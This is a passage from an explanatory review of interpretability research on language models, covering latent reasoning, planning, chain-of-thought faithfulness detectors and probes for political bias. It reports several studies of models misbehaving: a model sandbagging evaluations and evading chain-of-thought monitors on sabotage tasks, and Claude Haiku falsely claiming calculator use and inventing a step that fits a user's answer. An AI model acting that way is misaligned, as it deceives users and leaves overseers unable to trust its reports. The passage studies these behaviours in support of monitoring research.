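A swap could also succeed for the wrong reason if the California features already partly encoded "Sacramento". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, checks for this in newer models. For every token in the vocabulary, its method finds a direction in the residual stream that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token later. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

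*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same test on 50 two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers. Both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the replaced step had worked only by containing the answer.

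These rates are better evidence than one well-chosen prompt. The automated state swaps in Gemma-2-2B described earlier succeeded at a similar rate under looser rules. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut, or the direction for a single token may have captured only part of how the model represents the step.

Researchers outside Anthropic have found a comparable step by patching attention heads. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes puzzles in which Gemma-2-27B must infer a rule from examples, such as mapping a city to the capital of its country. The prompt never names the country, but a small set of heads identifies it. The researchers tested these heads by copying their activations from a puzzle about telephone calling codes into one about capitals.

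### Questions the model can't have memorised

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers the model can't have memorised, because no training text states them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then had them answer questions that required combining two facts, without writing out any reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real.

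Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions that combined real facts in unlikely ways, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
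| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers carry no information about the answer but give the model more token positions to compute with. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning mode can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any reply that showed reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

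These tests rule out most memorised answers but can't show which steps the model took. Tracing can identify a step, but researchers have mostly done this with familiar facts, where the model is likely to use shortcuts.

### Adding 36 and 59

A model could answer "36+59" from memory, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It could also follow the school method, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku does something else. Its graph has three parallel paths:

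- A rough path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- A second path estimates the sum with moderate precision.
- A last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. For example, if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the sum is 95.

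The last-digit path depends on "lookup" features, each of which responds to a particular combination, such as 6 and 9. There is a mathematical reason for this extra stage. Before its activation function, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, plus a constant:

$$h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$$

It follows that

$$h(6,9) + h(7,8) = h(6,8) + h(7,9)$$

A single feature cannot detect every sum ending in 5 directly from the two numbers if it adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. It would have to be active for both 6+9 and 7+8. The totals for 6+8 and 7+9 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold, and the feature would be wrongly active for that sum. A first set of features therefore has to detect particular combinations of numbers, and a later feature can respond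 to the combinations whose sums end in 5.

Interventions largely supported the three paths. Reversing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact. The two wrong answers mentioned earlier, 98 and 91, keep the 9 of 95 and change only the last digit, as the graph predicts. But no single rule accounts for both new digits, so the addition example only partly meets the third condition.

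A test outside arithmetic gave a more exact result. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active just before the year in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Memorised answers to sums couldn't explain this, because the text contains no sum.

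*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found independent support in a range of other models, where separate groups of MLP neurons produced the units, tens and hundreds, and altering the units group changed only the units digit. *Modular Arithmetic* calls the process structured and compositional, whereas Ameisen and colleagues, with similar evidence, describe several rules of thumb that give the right answer only together. When a user asked Haiku how it got 95, it answered that it had carried the 1, but neither paper's description matches this school method.

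Models can also use one result to calculate the next. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answered 49 with no written working. From the middle to late layers, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became the most active in turn. Activation patching confirmed that each value affected the answer at about the depth where it appeared.

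### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Haiku more likely to end on "habit", and adding a feature for "green" made it end on "green", which doesn't rhyme. These changes affected the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break.

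This evidence meets the three conditions for the final word, but planning should also affect the words before it. In the graph for "like", an earlier word in the same line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit" instead. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same behaviour on another couplet. Replacing the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

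Lindsey and colleagues also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the line ended with the intended word in 70% of cases. Not all of these lines led up to the word naturally. One, in a poem about a bot named Claude, was "who tried to be helpful and green".

### Planning across model sizes

Hanna and Ameisen turned this distinction into a definition. A model plans only if its representation of a future word meets two conditions:

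- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word later, after at least one other token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model has "Austin" in its activations when it reads "The capital of Texas", and then writes "is Austin". This could be forward planning, but it isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

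Researchers tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". Setting the accountant features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on failed examples made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models tend to write by default. Multiplying random features on the failed examples didn't help.

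The accountant features raise the logit of "an" largely through intermediate features, and not just because the two words often go together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the accountant features while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. Treating "an accountant" as a single long word would not explain the planning they also found in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" before it writes "1". The smaller models could do this subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

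The results for couplets were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply a new one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was about as likely to produce that rhyme after a line written under steering as after the original line, so steering had done little to make the earlier words lead up to the new rhyme.

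The graphs suggest why. Near the end of the second line, features that mark a line of verse as almost finished direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the rhyming sound. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model did plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers describe implicit planning as universal, even in the smallest models. In one test, they gave each model only the second line of a rhyming couplet it had written, without the last word, so it had nothing to rhyme with. Every model still completed the line with the original rhyme more often than chance.

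The difference may come from the tests. Removing the first line can reveal even a slight tendency in the wording. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered strongly towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. If so, small models do prepare for a rhyme, but only weakly.

The two groups also changed activations at the end of the first line, where the word itself gives the rhyming sound. Changing the rhyme there doesn't show that the model chose an ending in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the last word and the line break separately. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models studied, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. The researchers then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and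 Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, but they did switch when the researchers changed the last word.

At the line break, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore meet the first condition for an intermediate step but not the second. In Gemma, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and they account for most of the effect. The test used only five pairs of prompts, and Gemma's success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between the models, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

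### Longer problems

These experiments show that models can use intermediate results they never write down and sometimes choose a word before they reach it. But the experiments cover only short chains of one to three steps, or a single line of verse. A problem that takes pages to solve could require many more steps than a model can complete before it writes the next token.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a puzzle to measure how many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them down. Several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point, and the model has to name the first stop on the path that ends at a given target. It has to follow the path to find the answer, so longer paths require more steps. A tiny network trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed up to five after further training. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a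 few solved examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. Each figure is the largest number of steps at which the model did reliably better than chance, so the models did not necessarily solve most puzzles of that length.

The limit is partly on what models can learn when they are trained only on whether their answers are right. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with eight steps, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out each step solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in their study.

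Writing out steps also changes where a model keeps its intermediate results. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the most active word directions in Sonnet 4.5, its scores on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written steps replace some of the computation the model would otherwise do internally.

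There is less evidence about how far ahead a model plans. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could predict the next two tokens of a chain of thought fairly well, counting a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. Probes meet only the first of the three conditions, and a model could plan its general approach without representing the exact words.

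Tracing a long solution also differs from tracing a one-word answer like "Austin". A graph of the final token might show only that the model copied a number from the line above. The model might have chosen its method hundreds of tokens earlier, and that choice may not appear in any single token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, but they note that researchers have rarely tried this.

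## Whether written reasoning matches the internal computation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to read this chain of thought as a record of how the model got there. Three separate properties matter here:

- The reasoning is correct if each step is true and follows from what came before.
- It is faithful if it reports what the model computed.
- The answer depends on it if changing the written steps would change the answer.

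Suppose a user asks what 12 pens cost at £3 each and mentions that a friend got £36. The model writes "12 × 3 = 36, so the total is £36". The step is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model copied 36 from the user's message instead of multiplying. The final total could still depend on the written step. If a researcher changes the step to "12 × 3 = 38" and lets the model continue, it may well write "so the total is £38". A model could also write "12 × 3 = 35" and then answer £36, in which case the step is wrong and the answer doesn't depend on it.

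Anyone can check the multiplication. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, a researcher can edit the text and run the model from that point. Faithfulness is harder to test, because the researcher has to find out what the model computed. They can look inside the model, or change the friend's number and see whether the written product changes with it.

### A cosine worked out backwards

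Lindsey and colleagues traced one faithful reasoning step and two unfaithful ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the faithful case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed it finding the square root of 64, which matches its written reasoning.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was probably a guess. The researchers can't rule out that the graph missed some computation. For example, the model might favour certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

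In the last case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem multiplies the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which led to the digit Haiku wrote. Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it.

If 23,423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.76, which rounds to 0.8. Someone checking only for correctness might therefore accept the step.

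Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the user's number. On the square-root problem, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This experiment needs no access to the model's internals and is good evidence that the user's number determined the result. The graph also shows how Haiku used that number, through a division by 5 that appears nowhere in the written reasoning.

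Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the suggestion at all, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

Other evidence suggests that models often leave such influences out. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, describes an Anthropic study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The hints swayed the models, but the written reasoning often didn't mention them. The removal tests on commercial models described earlier had a similar result. Those experiments show that the text omits a cause, while the cosine trace also shows how the model made up a step that hides it.

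### Explanations written after the answer

In the example mentioned earlier, Haiku's written explanation of how it got 95 from 36+59 was that it added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" in that conversation and found the features they had seen in the shorter prompt, so the change of prompt doesn't account for the mismatch between the explanation and the computation. The explanation is partly right, because one path in the graph combines the 6 with the 9. But the graph has a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1.

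The researchers suggest that the model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add through whatever changes to its weights produce right answers. Neither process requires the explanation to describe the method the model uses.

Sometimes the written reasoning does match the internal computation. In another test, Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. Haiku answered "visual disturbances", then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features representing it were active before Haiku answered and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead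 suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder and bile-duct problems, which Haiku had also represented internally.

In a third medical case, Haiku recommended asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain, and it listed several heart conditions that such pain could indicate. Features for one of them, acute coronary syndrome, contributed to the answer but received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed that diagnosis against heart failure.

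### Finding wrong steps from their graphs

Reading graphs by hand is too slow for more than a few examples. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) automated part of the work in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), was first released in October 2025 and tests whether the graphs of wrong steps look different from those of correct ones.

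CRV uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a separate transcoder for each layer. It splits a chain of thought into steps, computes one attribution graph at the last token of each step, and prunes the graph to its most influential parts. It then turns the graph into a fixed list of numbers. These include:

- the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the spread of the other probabilities;
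- the average, maximum and variation of the features' activations, their influence, and how many are active in each layer;
- the density of the graph, its most connected nodes and the length of its paths.

A classifier built from many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong. Its inputs don't include what any feature means.

The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They compared it with methods that use only the model's output probabilities and methods that use its internal activations, including probes. The figures below give the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50.

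| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the other methods | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| CRV trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on Boolean only | – | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic only | 61.6 | – | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K only | 45.8 | 55.1 | – |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

CRV did best on every task it had been trained on, but it transferred poorly. After training on arithmetic, it did worse on word problems than a simple score based on the model's logits. It scored below chance on two of the transfers. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the poor transfer that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model.

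Even the arithmetic result would be hard to use in practice, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and a CRV threshold that catches 95% of them also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, CRV would catch 114 of the 120 errors but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would be errors. The best competing method would flag 63% of the correct steps.

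The shape of the graph contributed less than the statistics on individual features. Removing the measures of the graph's density, connections and paths lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the feature statistics lowered it to 88.3.

It also matters which token the graph explains. CRV builds its graph at the last token of a step, so the graph traces how the model predicts the first token after that step. CRV therefore looks for signs of an error in the model's state just after the model makes it, and doesn't trace how the model produced the wrong number or operation. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step instead, before the model had written the step being checked, the score fell to 86.0 on arithmetic but stayed at about 70 on GSM8K. On the GSM8K word problems, then, whatever CRV detects is already present before the model writes the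 mistake.

### Correcting two mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two errors. In one case, given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

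In the other case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gives the correct −41.

These are single examples, and the paper reports no success rate for such corrections. A feature in the last layer also acts almost directly on the next token, so setting it to zero may just have blocked the word "Multiply". The first experiment is reasonable evidence that the feature promoted the wrong operation, but it gives little evidence about why the model chose that operation.

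### What the labels measured

CRV's labels record whether a step is correct, so its scores don't measure faithfulness. If the data had included the cosine value that Haiku reached by working backwards, and that value had been acceptable, the step should have been labeled "correct" even though it was unfaithful.

For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step. As a separate check, the researchers had the original model write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program tested whether its value still matched that of the original expression. They kept only the steps on which the judge and the program agreed. They also discarded everything after the first error, because it is unclear whether a sound calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct.

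GSM8K steps are written in ordinary language, which a program can't easily check, so only the larger model labelled them. Four of the researchers compared its labels with their own on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps. They agreed with it 84% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach because most steps are correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 between the model and the researchers and 0.42 among the researchers. Most disagreements were about steps after a first error, and the final data exclude those steps.

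### Comparing circuits with written sentences

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a detector based on the idea that a faithful text should resemble the computation behind it. CIE-Scorer represents each chain of thought in two ways and measures the distance between them.

CIE-Scorer uses circuits to represent the model's internal reasoning. Tracing every token would take too much memory, so it selects a few from each sentence. It drops tokens that the model was nearly certain about, then replaces each remaining token with an alternative and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. Tokens score highly if the replacement changes the sentence's meaning or what the model predicts next. CIE-Scorer traces one graph per sentence from the last selected token, and a small neural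 network compresses the graph into a vector.

The external version represents the written text. For each sentence, it averages the model's layer 15 activations over all the tokens, and another small network converts the average to the same format as the circuit vectors.

Each version then becomes a network of sentences. Every sentence has a link to the next one, and sentences with similar vectors have stronger links. The distance between the two networks is

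$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - A'_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|x_i - x'_k\|^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for written sentence $i$, $x'_k$ is the vector for circuit $k$, and $A$ and $A'$ hold the strengths of the links. The numbers $\pi_{ik}$ describe how closely the calculation pairs sentence $i$ with circuit $k$, and it chooses the pairing that gives the smallest total. The first term compares how the sentences connect and the second compares their content, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

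Training uses chains of thought that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful. The loss is the distance $s$ between the two versions for a faithful example, and $\max(0, m - s)$ for an unfaithful one. Training therefore pulls the two versions together for faithful examples and pushes them apart for unfaithful ones until the distance reaches $m$.

Shen and colleagues tested the detector on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to four kinds of question. They compared it with CRV, which they retrained on the same labels, and with a language model that judged only the text. The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful examples that the detector finds.

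| Questions | Language-model judge | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9 (59.4) | Out of memory | 69.0 (60.8) |
| Common misconceptions | 61.1 (67.3) | 68.0 (66.7) | 78.0 (71.5) |
| Algebra | 73.7 (70.3) | 63.0 (62.8) | 77.0 (72.8) |
| Biomedicine | 70.2 (69.2) | Out of memory | 78.0 (79.7) |

CIE-Scorer had the best results on all four sets, but beat the next-best method by only 1.4 to 4.2 F1 points. (Another table in the paper roughly swaps the algebra and biomedical results.) CIE-Scorer used about half as much memory as CRV. A detector trained on the biomedical questions worked as well on logic as one trained on logic, but transfer to or from algebra was mostly poor.

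The labels, which come from the benchmark FaithCoT-Bench, again limit what these numbers mean. People marked chains of thought as unfaithful according to set criteria, mainly post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer already chosen, and spurious chains, whose steps look coherent but don't connect properly to the question or the answer. The annotators judged observable signs of these problems and had no independent record of what the model had computed, so CIE-Scorer learns to predict human judgements of faithfulness. A plausible false step, like Haiku's cosine, could pass as faithful.

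The distance doesn't independently measure faithfulness either, because training adjusts it to fit the labels. Both versions also come from the model's activations, although only one is supposed to represent the text.

The same benchmark shows how far faithfulness and dependence can differ. Shen and colleagues included five tests that alter the prompt or the written reasoning, for instance by adding mistakes or cutting the reasoning short, and check whether the answer changes. These tests matched the human labels only 35–72% of the time, as expected if they measure dependence rather than faithfulness.

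A better benchmark could use problems like the cosine one. Researchers can change the user's suggestion to find out whether a written step follows the suggestion or the calculation, then label the step accordingly.

### Newer models leave more unwritten

Developers rely on chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, usually by having another model read them. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. But Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training or further scaling could make chains of thought less useful to a monitor, and they built tests to track any decline.

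By September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease".

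The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitor noticing, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall.

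Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

A model that solves more problems internally needs the written steps less, so its answers may not depend on them even when the steps are accurate. A model with better control over its chain of thought can leave out what a monitor is looking for. Both findings make chains of thought weaker evidence of what the model computed, though neither shows that they are usually false. OpenAI and Lindsey both conclude that developers need ways to check models without relying on the written reasoning.

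### Answers of thousands of tokens

Attribution graphs are one such check, but each graph explains only one token, so a 5,000-token answer would need 5,000 graphs. At one minute per graph, roughly the time reported for a 14-billion-parameter model, computing them one after another would take about three and a half days, and someone would then have to interpret them. CRV and CIE-Scorer avoid most of this work by tracing one token per step or sentence, but they risk missing the token that matters.

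A researcher who traced only the numbers could easily miss the early multiplication in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). A graph of the wrong answer, 105, would probably lead back to the written 98 and 7, and a graph of "98" would lead to 7 and 14. Both calculations are correct. The model went wrong at the word "Multiply", where it chose the operation.

A graph can also show that a token depends on an earlier sentence, but another graph is needed to explain why the model wrote that sentence. The token-to-token scores described earlier can cover a whole answer with less compute, but they don't identify the computation in between.

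Tracing is therefore most useful when the researcher already doubts a particular step, such as a number that looks copied from the user. To find such steps in a long answer, it makes sense to start with tests that take less work. Researchers can delete or alter a passage, let the model continue several times, and see which changes affect the result. They need several runs because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

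## Political and value bias

A claim that a language model is politically biased can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

- The answer is slanted, meaning that it favours one side compared with a stated baseline, such as equal space for both sides.
- The model represents political positions, meaning that its activations differ between, for example, Democratic and Republican views.
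- That representation changed this particular answer.
- The model has a leaning of its own, meaning that it tends to favour one side whoever is asking and however they word the question.

Most studies of models' internals are about what a model represents, which is easy to mistake for its political leaning. Suppose two people ask whether the United States should require background checks for all gun sales, and one mentions volunteering for a Democratic campaign and the other for a Republican one. A capable model will probably represent this difference, if only because it helps to predict the rest of the conversation. A probe for party would then read "Democrat" in one conversation and "Republican" in the other. Since the model is the same in both, the readings describe the users rather than the model's own leaning.

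To find a leaning, a researcher has to compare the answers. Here are three imaginary models, with answers scored from −1 (strongly for background checks) to 1 (strongly against) and 0 as the baseline:

| | Democratic user | Republican user | No party mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that adapts to the user | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model that leans one way | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Model that does both | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

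A probe could detect the user's party equally well in all three models, including the one whose answers don't depend on it. Even the scores show a leaning only on this one question, and only relative to the zero point the researcher chose.

### Reading political positions from activations

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small open models to write statements in the voice of each of 552 American politicians, mostly members of Congress. Political scientists score each politician from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on the politician's votes. Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe for every attention head to predict this score from the head's activation.

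For politicians left out of training, predictions from the probe on each model's best head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, and more flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones. The models might have memorised facts about well-known politicians, so Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant.

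They then steered the models along the probes' directions while the models wrote essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of the essays, after a check showed that its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people of mixed politics. The strength of the steering correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.40 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.38 for Vicuna-7b.

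This is good evidence that the model represents political views, and it shows that the directions can influence text. But the prompts named the politician, so the probes learned to recognise whose views the model was imitating. A model needs that information to write like both Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul.

Without steering, all three models wrote essays that were rated somewhat liberal. For Mistral, however, the probe readings on essays about policy issues suggested a possible conservative skew. A probe is a poor measure of a text's slant when its readings indicate the opposite slant from the text itself.

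Other researchers have extended these methods. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) studied whether directions learned from politicians' scores also affect a model's decisions in other political tasks, and called for more work on how political and other social dimensions interact inside models. Nourji (2026) applied the probing to the European Parliament to see whether the same heads matter in both systems. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found that steering reliably changed models' stated positions in several languages.

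A single left–right scale can also conflate separate issues, since a party may be nationalist on immigration and left-wing on the economy. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses four scales instead: economic, diplomatic, civil and social. The researchers had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and looked for a direction for each position in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

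In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, classed as left-wing, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for state authority, classed as right-wing. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. A researcher who probed only layer 8 could therefore mistake one position for the other. Linear probes identified the side of new statements with an average accuracy of 92–96%, depending on the model. They also generalized better to statements from other sources than a single left–right probe did. This matters because a probe trained on GPT-4o's writing could learn its style.

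Hu and colleagues also found that a model's final answer can differ from what its earlier layers suggest. They asked Llama 3 8B about taxing the rich to help the poor and steered it toward the political right. The likely next token in the middle layers became "negative", but in the last two layers it changed to "subject", as in "This is a subjective question", and the model did not give a right-wing answer.

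### Before and after alignment training

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe at layer 18 gave a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 phrases on contested issues, changing its activations by 15–30% of their length. Steered to the left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal health coverage. Steered to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the view, along with a made-up figure, to a real Republican congressman. Steering also changed answers about the American Dream and the best places to live, but not about which car to buy.

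The paper gives examples rather than a success rate, and it doesn't compare the partisan direction with random directions. In some examples, steering had the opposite of its intended effect. Steering in either direction made the model oppose repealing Obamacare, and steering to the right made it defend the legality of adding judges to the Supreme Court. Removing the direction didn't reliably make the model neutral. After removal, for example, it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care".

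Tam concludes that when the model infers a user's party, it gives answers that fit that party. The steering experiments don't test this, because they changed the activations directly and never varied the user. The gun-control comparison would be a more direct test.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the same model before and after alignment training to find out where the partisan structure comes from. This training teaches a model to follow instructions and meet its developer's standards of behaviour. On 84 prompts, the earlier version's outputs often favoured one side, though not always the same one. For example, it produced text describing abortion access as "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All as "a disaster for the American people". The aligned version produced balanced summaries, and its scores on the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the earlier range.

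Oddly, the aligned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to split this number into its sources:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A constant set by the tweets used to train the autoencoder | 0.114 |
| Features active on the prompt | 0.041 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 |

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it does not reflect any particular answer. Most of the contribution from active features came from a single feature, which responds to numbered points and formal citations. Republicans used that style more often in the tweets, so a neatly organised answer scores as slightly Republican. Someone using only the probe could have reported a conservative bias that came mostly from the dataset and the layout.

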